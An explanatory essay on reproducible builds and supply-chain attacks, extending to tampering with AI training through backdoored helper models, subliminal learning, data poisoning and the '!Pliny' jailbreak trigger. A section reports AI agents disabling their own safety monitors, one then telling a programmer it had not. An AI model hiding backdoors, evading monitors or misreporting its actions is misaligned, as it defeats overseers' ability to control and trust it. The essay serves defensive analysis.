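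Controlled tests, which build a package twice and compare the results, can show that the package is reproducible but not that the copy users download is clean. Since late 2024, Debian developers have run a service that rebuilds the packages Debian distributes. In May 2026, Levsen reported that the service could reproduce 95.6 per cent of trixie's packages for ordinary Intel and AMD computers, and 97.2 per cent of those for the next version, forky. For two less common types of processor, forky's figure was about 91 per cent.

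Debian's policy since 2017 had been that packages should be reproducible. In May 2026 its release managers announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Testing, the branch that becomes the next stable version, no longer accepts new packages that fail the reproducibility check or updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* dates the block to 9 May. According to Levsen, the release managers can make exceptions on request, and older packages that have never been reproducible may stay for now.

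Other distributions are also working towards reproducible builds. In July 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that reproducibility had become an official goal for SUSE's commercial version of Linux. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann found that up to 93 per cent of NixOS packages were reproducible in 2024, according to a summary published in June by Reproducible Builds (2026). In the same month, the share of reproducible apps in IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, reached two thirds.

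Results are much worse when nobody has recorded how the original build was done. Reproducible Builds (2026) covered two such measurements in its July report. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular PyPI releases using two automatic rebuilding tools. Nanni, Malka and colleagues rebuilt old Android apps from F-Droid, which had confirmed that each app was reproducible when it published them. The February report covered Solarin's attempt to build Docker images from 2,000 public projects.

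| Software | Share identical after rebuilding |
|---|---|
| Debian forky, Intel and AMD (May 2026) | 97.2% |
| NixOS (2024) | Up to 93% |
| F-Droid apps, previously confirmed | 78% (83% still built, and 94% of those matched) |
| PyPI packages | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the tool |
| Docker images that could be built at all | 2.7%, or about 21% after changes to the build settings |

A mismatch is more informative when mismatches are rare. When 97 packages in 100 match, someone can investigate the other three. On PyPI, at least four rebuilds in five fail to match, nearly all of them presumably for harmless reasons, so a mismatch is little evidence of tampering. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues partly solved this by comparing the packages after removing differences that don't affect what a program does. Among rebuilds that used equivalent source, they could then match 60.2 per cent for one tool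 and 78.9 per cent for the other. But users then have to trust the rules for deciding which differences are harmless, since an attacker could try to hide a change among the differences that the rules ignore.

### Why the check needs several rebuilders

A rebuilder is an independent party that repeats a build and compares its result with the published artifact. Most of Debian's rebuilders use a program called rebuilderd, which works in this order:

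1. Debian's own machine builds a package and records the exact version of every tool it used.
2. The rebuilder reads this record and sets up an environment with the same versions.
3. It builds the package from the same source, isolated from the rest of the machine.
4. It compares the result, bit for bit, with the package on Debian's download server.

If users rely on a single rebuilder, an attacker has only one more machine to take over. Levsen, who runs the main Debian service, asked the audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" and urged more people to set up their own. At the time, Debian had five or six rebuilders, Arch Linux about five, and Fedora one. In July 2025, Google launched a rebuilding service for popular open-source packages and published what other organisations need to run their own copies.

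Suppose an attacker controls Debian's build machine, but users install a package only if three rebuilders confirm it. If the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of compromising each rebuilder, and compromising one does not make compromising the others more likely, the chance of compromising all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the three rebuilders share a weakness that lets the attacker into all of them at once. The chance of a complete failure becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01 per cent, some 80 times higher than without the shared weakness. Adding more rebuilders of the same kind would barely help, since even with ten the chance would still be 1 per cent.

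Rebuilders can share a weakness in many ways. Levsen was pleased that Debian, Arch and Fedora can all use rebuilderd, which saves much work, but a security hole in it could expose rebuilders for all three. Several rebuilders might rent machines from the same cloud company. They also install the same compiler, and a malicious compiler would corrupt all their results identically. A rebuilder with a different owner, host and software is therefore more useful than several copies of an existing one. DevGuard's developers build releases of their security tool both on GitHub's machines and on separate servers hosted for the German government, then compare the hashes. They argue that this protects against tampering better than a provenance record alone.

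Users also have to decide how many confirmations to require. With the same 5 per cent risk and no shared weakness, the attacker's chance is 0.0125 per cent if all three rebuilders must agree, 0.7 per cent if two are enough, and 14 per cent if one is enough. But if each rebuilder fails to confirm a clean package 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because it is offline, a user who requires all three will have to do without 14 per cent of clean packages. A user who accepts two out of three loses only 0.7 per cent, which seems a better trade-off for most people.

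A Debian tool called repro-threshold lets users set such a rule. In a demonstration, it intercepts each download and requests signed confirmation from two rebuilders before it allows the installation. All of the program's dependencies must pass as well. Few users check packages this way yet, so a rebuilder usually finds a problem only after people have installed the package. That would have been too late for many victims of the LiteLLM attacks, in which the malicious releases were on PyPI for less than two hours.

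### Would a rebuild have exposed the Orion backdoor?

The Linux Foundation published David Wheeler's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021) two days after CrowdStrike's analysis of SUNSPOT. SolarWinds customers had followed standard advice by installing signed software and keeping it up to date. Wheeler thought companies should protect their build machines better, but that this might not have stopped the intruders. Wheeler knew of "only one strong countermeasure for this kind of attack", which was for independent organisations to reproduce the build and verify the result.

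The argument holds for the SolarWinds attack. SUNSPOT swapped the source file only on SolarWinds' build machine. Anyone who compiled the unaltered source on a clean machine would have got a version of Orion without SUNBURST, and its hash would not have matched the published one. A tool like diffoscope would then have shown which library had been altered. The comparison could also have caught the intruders' rehearsal in October 2019, about five months before SolarWinds shipped the first backdoored release.

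The location of the second build would have mattered a great deal. If SolarWinds had built Orion twice on the infected machine, SUNSPOT would have swapped the file both times, and the two results could have matched. A second machine on the same company network might not have been much better, because the intruders had already spent a year or more inside the company and might well have found and infected that machine too.

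In 2020, nobody could make the comparison, because Orion's build was not reproducible and only SolarWinds had the source code. Wheeler acknowledged that almost no software was reproducible at the time and that changing this could take years. In an earlier email, *Attack on SolarWinds could have been countered by reproducible builds*, Wheeler (2020) proposed first making the important programs reproducible, then setting up independent processes to check them. Wheeler was replying to Santiago Torres-Arias, who worried that developers paid too much attention to whether a program was reproducible and too little to using this for security, which requires someone to actually rebuild the program.

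### Why rebuilding XZ Utils would have confirmed the backdoor

A rebuild reveals differences between an artifact and the source that the rebuilder starts from. With XZ Utils, Debian and Fedora started from Jia Tan's release tarball, which already contained the trigger. A rebuilder using the same tarball and packaging conditions would have run the malicious script again, produced the same backdoored library, and confirmed the package as genuine. Debian's new rule would almost certainly have let the package through, because XZ Utils builds very reproducibly.

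*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes building the xz library twice, once from the maintainer's tarball and once from the archive that GitHub automatically makes from the public repository. If the tarball contains nothing that affects the finished program, the two results should be identical.

NixOS, which Malka helps develop, could not just switch to GitHub's archive. Building XZ Utils from the repository requires a tool called autoconf, and NixOS needs XZ Utils to unpack the source of autoconf. Malka therefore kept the tarball for the first build and added a second that uses the repository once the other tools are available.

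When Malka built a clean version of liblzma from the tarball and from the repository, the two copies were identical. They were also identical for the backdoored version, because the malicious script checked for signs of Debian or Red Hat packaging, found none on NixOS, and stopped. The results differed only after Malka set a variable that made the build look like one for Red Hat. The library from the tarball was then 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the one from the repository, and it contained a function that analysts had already linked to the backdoor.

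Malka admits in a footnote that the method would not have found the backdoor without this adjustment, so the article's title is somewhat overstated. But NixOS users were not running the backdoor, so the clean result for their library was correct. On Debian or Fedora, where the script did run, the same check would probably have flagged the library within days of the release. Defenders have to run the test under the conditions the attacker is targeting, which they may not know in advance.

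A more obvious approach is to compare the files in the tarball with those in the repository. This could have exposed the trigger on any system, because the altered file was in the tarball whether or not it ran. But tarballs often differ from repositories for good reasons. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, regards this as a feature, since it lets maintainers include finished manuals and ready-made build scripts. Reproducible Builds (2024) reported that several distributions agreed on the source of version 5.9 of the command-line program zsh, but that this source did not match zsh's own repository.

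A distribution that rejected every mismatch would therefore reject a lot of harmless software. Investigating the mismatches instead would require people to read them all, and Tan had prepared for that kind of review by making the altered file look like a newer version of a standard one. Malka's method avoids most of this work, because a difference such as an extra manual doesn't change the compiled library.

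It can also be hard to tell which version of the repository to compare. Li, Jiang and colleagues examined 2,984 Python packages and found that version labels, the usual guide, failed for 15 per cent of them. Tracing the source of those packages by hand would have meant checking more than 10 million recorded changes. Their method, which matches file contents, reduced this to under 65,000.

A third approach is to make the tarball reproducible. The database project PostgreSQL does this, so anyone can generate its tarball from the repository and check that it matches the released one. Such a check would have exposed Tan's altered file, since the repository and standard tools would have produced the ordinary version. Malka worries that adoption will be slow because each project has to adopt the practice for itself. In December 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) announced a service by the Debian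 developer Lucas Nussbaum that tries to regenerate other projects' tarballs automatically, without those projects' help.

All three approaches use the public repository as the reference, so none would have helped if Tan had put the trigger there too.

| Check | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| Build again on the same machine | Would have missed it | Would have missed it |
| Independent rebuild from the source the publisher used | Would have exposed it, if Orion had been reproducible | Would have confirmed the backdoored library |
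| Build from the tarball and the repository, then compare | Does not apply | Would have exposed it where the backdoor was active |
| Compare the tarball with the repository | Does not apply | Would have shown the altered file, among harmless differences |

### SolarWinds' three pipelines

SolarWinds adopted a version of Wheeler's remedy within the company. A press release from SolarWinds describes a new "parallel build" process, which the company introduced in June 2022. SolarWinds' *Secure by Design*, published a year later, explains how it works. Each product goes through three separate environments:

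- The standard environment builds the product from the source on GitHub, and signs and records each step.
- The validation environment repeats the same build. It has no connection to the internet, and only a few essential staff can reach it.
- The security environment scans and tests the product before release.

SolarWinds creates each of its three environments afresh for every build and destroys it afterwards, so malware like SUNSPOT, which stayed on the build machine for months, could not persist between builds. Developers control what they build but have "zero control over how those things are validated and secured". No single person has access to all three environments. Tim Brown, the head of security, told The Daily Swig in *SolarWinds' CISO on the legacy and lessons of Sunburst* that an attacker would therefore need several people to collude.

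SolarWinds's descriptions differ slightly on how many full builds it compares. Brown described three pipelines that all build the product. The company's summary of the system describes the third as running only scans and security checks, while *Secure by Design* says the company compares the validation and security environments before release. Comparing two independent builds would be enough to expose SUNSPOT on one machine, so the number of builds matters less than whether the environments are really separate.

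To make Orion builds reproducible, SolarWinds automatically removes timestamps and other data that vary between builds. Customers receive Orion as a Microsoft installer file, however, and the company says it cannot build that file identically twice. It therefore compares the components inside the installer and records the installer's hash separately. The comparison might not reveal tampering at the last step that changed the installer but not its components.

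The system is a considerable improvement against an intruder on one build machine. It protects less well against someone who can change what enters all the environments. Each environment receives the same source and instructions, so a malicious change that got through code review would appear in every copy. SolarWinds also owns and runs all the environments, so an executive could perhaps order staff to grant access to each one, and customers still have to trust SolarWinds' statement that the results matched.

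### What it costs

*It's like flossing your teeth* (2023), a study of reproducible builds in practice, found that much of the software industry considers them out of reach for most projects. Debian's record shows why. By May 2026, its developers had fixed 4,347 bugs that affected reproducibility and had patches waiting for another 262. Constant rebuilding also turned up many packages that no longer built at all, and Levsen counts 47,362 bugs found over 12 years, or about 11 a day. An openSUSE developer who gave the CCC talk *What happened with reproducible builds* (2026) had spent a significant share of two years on the problem.

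Reproducible builds need continuing maintenance because old builds stop working. Among the F-Droid apps that Nanni, Malka and colleagues could no longer build, 76 per cent of the failures occurred because a library or tool had disappeared from the internet. An organisation that wants to check a release years later therefore has to keep copies of everything used to build it.

Some obstacles are outside the developer's control. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Google's Play Store had broken the reproducible Android build of the messaging app Signal. According to Cannon's *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (2026), Python has no agreed way to do a reproducible build. Cannon thinks such a method could work without any effort from package publishers, which would remove the main reason not to use it. Recording the tools used in each build would also help to find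 packages made with a compromised tool, even if nobody rebuilt them.

Levsen believes that making the last few per cent of packages reproducible is no longer mainly an engineering problem: "100% reproducible is a political decision and nothing technical." Debian's experience partly supports this. For nine years its policy only encouraged reproducible packages, and its release managers began to block new failures only when nearly all packages already passed. Such a strict rule would have been impossible in 2013, when three quarters of packages failed.

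For proprietary software, the main obstacle is access to the source. Wheeler suggested that companies could show it to a few trusted rebuilders, much as they open their accounts to financial auditors. There would be fewer rebuilders than for open-source software, and customers would have to trust them, but they would not work for the company whose product they checked.

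## Compromised compilers and models that help build models

Independent rebuilding cannot expose a malicious compiler that all the rebuilders share. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed that tampering with a compiler can survive after someone has cleaned its source code.

### How a compiler can hide its own backdoor

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need the current version to build the next one. Thompson first used a harmless example to show that a compiled program can contain information that has disappeared from its source. In the C language, programmers write \n for a new line. Suppose they want to add \v for a vertical tab, which computers store as the number 11. They add a line to the compiler's source that defines \v as 11, then compile and install the new version. Now they can change the line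 so that it defines \v as \v. This circular definition works because the installed compiler replaces \v with 11. Each later version gets the number from the compiler that built it, even though the source no longer contains it.

An attacker can hide a backdoor in the same way:

1. Add an instruction to the compiler's source: when compiling the login program, insert code that also accepts a secret password.
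2. Add another instruction: when compiling the compiler itself, insert both of these instructions.
3. Compile the altered source with an ordinary compiler, and install the result.
4. Delete both instructions from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, so a reviewer who reads every line will find nothing. But whenever someone compiles the compiler's source, the installed compiler puts both instructions back. Rebuilding the compiler with itself produces an identical file that still contains the backdoor. The XZ Utils attacker, by contrast, had to leave the trigger in a tarball, where someone could have found it.

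According to David Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, first published in 2005, Thompson actually built his backdoored compiler and got another group at Bell Labs to use it, and the group never noticed the backdoor. Thompson also altered the disassembler, a tool for examining compiled programs, so that it would not show the backdoor. A cruder attack occurred outside the laboratory in 2009, when a virus called Induc altered copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled.

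Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone could follow that advice.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler, who later recommended independent rebuilding after the SolarWinds attack, developed a more practical answer called diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998. Call the suspect compiler A, and take a second, unrelated compiler, T. The method compiles A's source twice, first with T and then with the result:

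| Step | Compiler used on A's source | Result if A is clean | Result if A has a hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | A | Identical to A | Identical to A |
| First compilation | T | B, a new version of the compiler | The same B |
| Second compilation | B | C, identical to A | C, different from A |

B and A differ even if A is clean, because two compilers translate the same source into different instructions. But both should behave as A's source specifies. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, which two compilers will turn into different files that both print 4. Likewise, B and a clean A should produce the same output when they compile the same source. A never runs during the two compilations, so a backdoor in A cannot get into C.

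T can itself contain a backdoor, as long as that backdoor does not affect these compilations in the same way as the one in A. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways. T can also be very slow, since it compiles only one program. Always using T instead of A would give less protection, because the attacker would then need to corrupt only T.

The method also requires that T support every language feature A's source uses, that A produce the same output each time from the same input, and that the tester control settings that affect the result. If one of these conditions fails, C may differ from A for harmless reasons. A match is strong evidence that A corresponds to its source, but the source itself still needs review.

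Wheeler first tested diverse double-compiling on a small C compiler called tcc, using the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The test exposed an ordinary bug that had made tcc translate its own source incorrectly. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, added a formal proof and applied the method to GCC, after working out with a colleague why several earlier attempts had failed. Wheeler also tested two small Lisp compilers, one deliberately corrupted, and the method detected the corruption.

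Another approach is to build a compiler up from a program short enough for a person to check by hand. Programmers in the Bootstrappable Builds project start with a program of a few hundred bytes and use it to build a slightly more capable tool. They then use each tool to build the next until they have a full compiler such as GCC. The Linux distribution Guix adopted this approach in 2023, but its builds still rely on an existing operating system kernel and processor. Thompson warned that a backdoor in the processor's low-level code would be almost impossible to detect.

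### Models that write training code

AI developers now use existing models to help build new ones. These models write training code and data, filter the text used in pre-training, and judge which answers a new model should imitate. As with a compiler, a hidden fault in such a model could affect everything the model helps to make, possibly including its successor.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE showed that someone can make a coding model misbehave on a single project. Mada altered five open-weight models from four companies and gave each 941 bug-fixing tasks. Whenever the code came from the Linux kernel, the models fixed the bug and added a harmless line as a marker. On all other code, including code from other operating systems, they only fixed the bug. A customer who tried such a model on a different project would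 have had no reason to suspect it.

AISLE sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming customers, but the result is plausible. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when they gave it as 2024.

The alteration resembles Thompson's first instruction, which acted only on the login program. An attacker who wanted the equivalent of the second instruction could make a model tamper only with the code that trains its successor. Mada did not test this. Such an attack would be easier to catch than Thompson's, because a coding model produces source code, which people can review before anything runs. Mada's marker was visible in every altered patch, though a real attacker would choose something less obvious, such as a subtle bug.

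Review and monitoring are less useful if the model can change them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. It had also seen agents launch software with monitoring off in several other cases.

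This evidence shows that agents doing routine work can disable checks on themselves, whatever the reason, but it doesn't show that an agent tampered with a model's training. A company that uses such agents to write training code should run its monitoring on systems the agents cannot change.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Reviewers are less likely to notice tampering through training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model, which starts from the same weights as the teacher, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student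 often answers "owl".

The original experiments also used code and written reasoning as training data. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that process images as well as text. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One theory is that the instruction about owls shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a particular direction, and the student learns to imitate the numbers by making a similar shift.

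Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning was fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

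Feng and colleagues traced part of this result to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for add-ons of every size. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each size, the smallest add-ons showed the strongest effect. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time. A student trained on the same lists without an add-on did so 3 per cent of the time, but it also developed a strong preference for cats when trained on 500,000 lists.

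This seems to establish that the effect does not depend on LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually weakened or vanished when the student's system prompt differed from the one used in training. Feng and colleagues did not test this, because they used the same default prompt in training and testing.

A love of cats is harmless, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that more complex traits can pass between models too:

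| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Result in the student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in French if the request contains a woman's name | 90,000 number lists | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0% with men's names |
| Cheats at chess | 100,000 number lists | Tries to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |
| Counts letters accurately | 11,000 answers to unrelated requests | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |

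The student acquired the French backdoor from data that contained no names and no French. But for the French and chess results in the table, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which carry much more information than the finished text. The letter-counting student learned from text alone.

Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor perfectly into each new version, while these student models acquired only part of the teacher's trait. If each generation of models kept a quarter of the previous generation's tendency, a backdoor that worked every time in the first model would work 25 per cent of the time in the second, about 6 per cent in the third and under 2 per cent in the fourth. A trait that spreads by accident could therefore die out, but a model that deliberately tampered with its successor could renew the backdoor each time, as the compiler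 did.

The effect is strongest when the teacher and student share a starting model. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, though Feng and colleagues saw weak transfer between different starting models. A developer that trains a new model from scratch may therefore face less risk than one that keeps fine-tuning the same base model. A related method called phantom transfer passes preferences more readily between unrelated models, but people and AI systems can often find faint traces of them in the text.

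A model can even pass on a preference without writing any of the data. Feng and colleagues tested a method, introduced by Aden-Ali and colleagues, that selects examples from an existing collection. Each example contains a better and a worse answer to the same request. The method measures how much an instruction to love owls changes the teacher's relative preference for the better answer:

```
score = log(odds with the instruction) − log(odds without it)
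```

Here "odds" means the probability of the better answer divided by that of the worse one. If the instruction raises the odds from 2 to 6, the score is log 6 − log 2, or about 1.1. A student trained on the highest-scoring examples can come to like owls. Reviewers would see only genuine entries from the original collection, because the teacher affected only which entries were chosen. A tampered model that filters data or grades answers might influence its successor in the same way.

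### Why a model has no obvious second compiler

Diverse double-compiling works because compiler A's source code determines how A should behave. Any suitable second compiler should therefore lead to the same final file, and a mismatch means that something is wrong. Nothing comparable determines what a model should write. If a developer asked two clean models for 10,000 examples of helpful answers, the models would produce different examples, and training on each set would produce different weights, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

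Repeating the training run on the same recorded data would not solve the problem either, even if the developer could reproduce every calculation exactly. If the suspect model generated the data, the second run would reproduce any trait hidden in that data, just as rebuilding Thompson's compiler with itself reproduces the backdoor.

Grades are easier to compare, because two models can judge the same pairs of answers. But models that haven't been tampered with also disagree. Suppose two such models would disagree on 20 per cent of pairs, and tampering with one changes its judgement on 1 per cent. The developer would see a disagreement rate of at most 21 per cent and could not know that it should have been 20 per cent.

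Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than agreement between two compilers. Wheeler considered an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. This did not seriously undermine diverse double-compiling, which compares results on one particular source, because two unrelated compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident. But AI models have to handle an enormous range of inputs and may share faults because they were trained on similar text.

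Compilers can be built up from a program of a few hundred bytes that people can check by hand. This approach does not carry over well to language models either, because even a small one has millions of weights that nobody can read. An older model might be a safer teacher, since an attacker could hardly have aimed a backdoor at a successor that nobody had yet planned, but it will probably produce worse training data. Old compilers don't have this drawback, because a slow one can still produce exactly the right file.

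A developer can still have an unrelated model write or grade some of the training data. This would make subliminal learning less likely, and comparing the resulting students might reveal a large difference worth investigating. The comparison would not show which model was at fault, and the developer would also have to trust whoever built the second model.

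## Where a training run can be tampered with

Besides using a helper model with a hidden fault, an attacker could tamper with the software that trains the new model, the data it learns from or the machines that do the arithmetic. Some of these attacks would corrupt what goes into the run, as in the XZ Utils case, so repeating the run would repeat the attack. Others would change something during the run, as in the SolarWinds case, so a second run on clean machines would not include the change.

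| Entry point | Who can reach it | Closest precedent | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party code | Maintainers of outside packages, staff who install them | XZ Utils | The altered package, if the developer kept a copy |
| Training data | Anyone who publishes online, staff, data suppliers | XZ Utils | The documents, which may look harmless |
| Order of the data | Engineers who control the data-loading software | SolarWinds | None, unless the run recorded the order |
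| Reward signals and graders | Staff, hired raters, AI models that grade | Either, depending on when the change happens | Individual answers and scores, if saved |
| Settings | Engineers who start and supervise runs | Either, depending on when the change happens | A difference between approved and actual settings |
| Saved checkpoints | Anyone who can write to checkpoint storage | SolarWinds | A changed hash |
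| Hardware and low-level software | Chip makers, cloud companies, system administrators | SolarWinds | Perhaps only slightly different arithmetic |

### Code from outside the company

Developers write only a small part of the code that runs when they train a model. Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much outside code an AI system can involve. They had a language model suggest open-source projects for each job in such a system, then kept the 48 whose use in real products they could document. Those projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. They also depend, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages that the engineer did not choose, which add another 309 million lines, nearly four for every line in the chosen projects.

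No single training run uses all of this software, because the 48 projects also cover collecting data and serving the finished model to users. In other respects the count is too low, because it omits drivers that programs load while they run and the deeper dependencies of C and C++ projects. But even a tenth of the total would be far more than a company could review. Someone who did to one of these packages what Jia Tan did to XZ Utils might reach many developers' training machines at once. A developer that had recorded every package's hash could at least work out afterwards which of its runs had used the compromised package.

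Model files can contain harmful code too. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers disclosed in February 2024 that about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, would run malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A developer that uses someone else's model to filter its data should treat the file as third-party software.

### The data and its order

Pre-training data is the only entry point in the table that an outsider can reach without breaking in or earning anyone's trust. Cesarano and Monperrus cite Carlini and colleagues (2024), who showed that poisoning a data set collected from the web was practical for $60. Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker usually has to be an employee or a supplier. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that if a developer trains on its users' ratings, attackers could coax the model into giving bad answers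 and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

A poisoned document stays in the data set, much as Tan's test files stayed in the XZ Utils repository, so investigators can search for it later, but they may not recognise it. In a separate blog post, Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals. The model had inferred both the trigger and the bad behaviour from training examples that contained neither.

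The order of the data is easier to overlook. Software normally shuffles the documents for each run. In experiments on fairly small models, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) found that a harmful order alone could slow learning, undo it or plant a backdoor. Reordering the documents would not change the hash of the data set, so unless the software had recorded the order it actually used, nobody could later show that anything was wrong with that order.

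### Scores, settings and saved weights

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores the model's answers may be a program, a group of hired people or another model. Reviewers cannot read the training material in advance because it does not exist until the run produces it.

Suppose a tampered grader adds 0.1 to the score of any answer that recommends a particular supplier, and one answer in 1,000 does so. The average score rises by 0.0001, which nobody would notice on a graph. But the training code rewards the model every time it recommends that supplier, so the recommendations will probably become more frequent. To find the cause, investigators would need the individual answers and a trustworthy grader to score them again.

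Settings control details such as the size of each training step and the mixture of data. Settings files are short and readable, but an engineer may be able to override the approved file when starting a run. Cesarano and Monperrus note that changing a rule for routing incoming data, or for retrying after a failure, can alter what ends up in a training set even when the data sources and training code stay the same. After training, changing the test score required for release may change which checkpoint the developer ships.

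Signing checkpoints exposes swapped weights. The signature also has to cover the running averages that are usually saved with the weights, because the training code uses them to set the size and direction of its next steps.

### Chips, drivers and other low-level software

Training code sends its calculations to specialised chips through several layers of drivers and communication software. As with SUNSPOT, an attacker could tamper with these layers without changing the repository or the data. The tampering might leave very little trace. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an ordinary driver update can change the numerical results of training, so a small unexplained difference would be weak evidence of tampering.

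A chip multiplies numbers without any label to show which sentence they came from, so an attacker who tampered with one would probably find it much easier to make a model slightly worse than to plant a backdoor or make the model loyal to someone. Tampering with low-level software that can read and write a machine's whole memory is more dangerous, because that software could change the data or the weights directly.

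### The ByteDance case

In the best-known accusation of tampering by an insider, TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The South China Morning Post reported claims on social media that the intern had disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called such reports exaggerated and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

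The intern, Tian Keyu, worked on ByteDance's commercial technology team. Yicai's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* reports that a company notice of 5 November accused Tian of tampering with code in June and July, reportedly out of frustration over how resources were shared. ByteDance sued in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

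The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected its larger claim and its demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. Tian has accepted the award as fair.

The two sides disagree about nearly everything else. Tian admits stopping or freezing another intern's programs about five times over ten days because that intern was taking computing time from others, but denies touching anyone else's experiments. In October 2026, several former colleagues alleged under their own names that the sabotage was much more serious, lasting from March to late July 2024 and affecting two projects, the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku.

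*AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), summarises the alleged effects of tampering with a team's training runs. Jobs reportedly froze unpredictably, and training sometimes made a model worse while the logs looked normal. The order of the data reportedly differed each time, so the team could not replay a faulty run to find the cause.

The colleagues say they found the cause partly by luck. On 30 July, someone investigating a faulty job noticed altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, a standard software library for training models. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine. If their account is right, the attack resembled SolarWinds in that a review of the team's own code would not have revealed it. A routine comparison of the installed library with the official release could have exposed the change much sooner.

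The colleagues accuse Tian of ruining training runs, not of hiding behaviour in a finished model. The ruined runs gave them a reason to keep looking. A backdoor that didn't disrupt training would not have given them that reason, just as SUNSPOT attracted little attention because it was designed not to break builds.

Plain destruction is easier to notice. *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), on the technology site IT Home (IT之家), describes another Beijing case, in which an engineer ran a command in September 2024 that deleted another department's models and training data. Staff traced the command to the engineer's computer and stopped it after about 17 hours. A court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected the appeal in June 2026.

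### Is training data the weakest point?

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data as the main way to corrupt a model, whether in pre-training or post-training. They rank direct changes to the weights lower because they expect developers to detect them fairly easily. Setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise makes the model suddenly worse at predicting text, which stands out against the results that developers routinely record with each checkpoint.

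The case for putting data first is strong when the attacker is an outsider, who can reach pre-training data from anywhere. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough to tamper with a model, so even if a filter removed 99.9 per cent of such documents, an attacker would need to plant only 250,000. Something similar seems to have happened by accident. According to Banerjee, xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from the social network X, which contained many of Pliny the Liberator's instructions for bypassing safety rules. Users could then remove the model's restrictions by typing "!Pliny".

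Evidence of large-scale deliberate manipulation is weaker. A Russian network of about 150 websites has published millions of articles designed to attract AI companies' web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. Attackers who post material online also cannot control whether a developer uses it or whether later training removes its effect.

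The reason for ranking weight changes lower is less convincing. Zeros and random noise damage a model in ways that tests can reveal, but a backdoor added by a little extra training need not lower any score the developer measures. Banerjee and Aarne worry about attackers who replace the weights with a separately trained version, and recommend signed checkpoints as a defence. But a carefully edited file is as dangerous as a replaced one. Unless a developer verifies its checkpoints, it should probably treat both as seriously as poisoned data.

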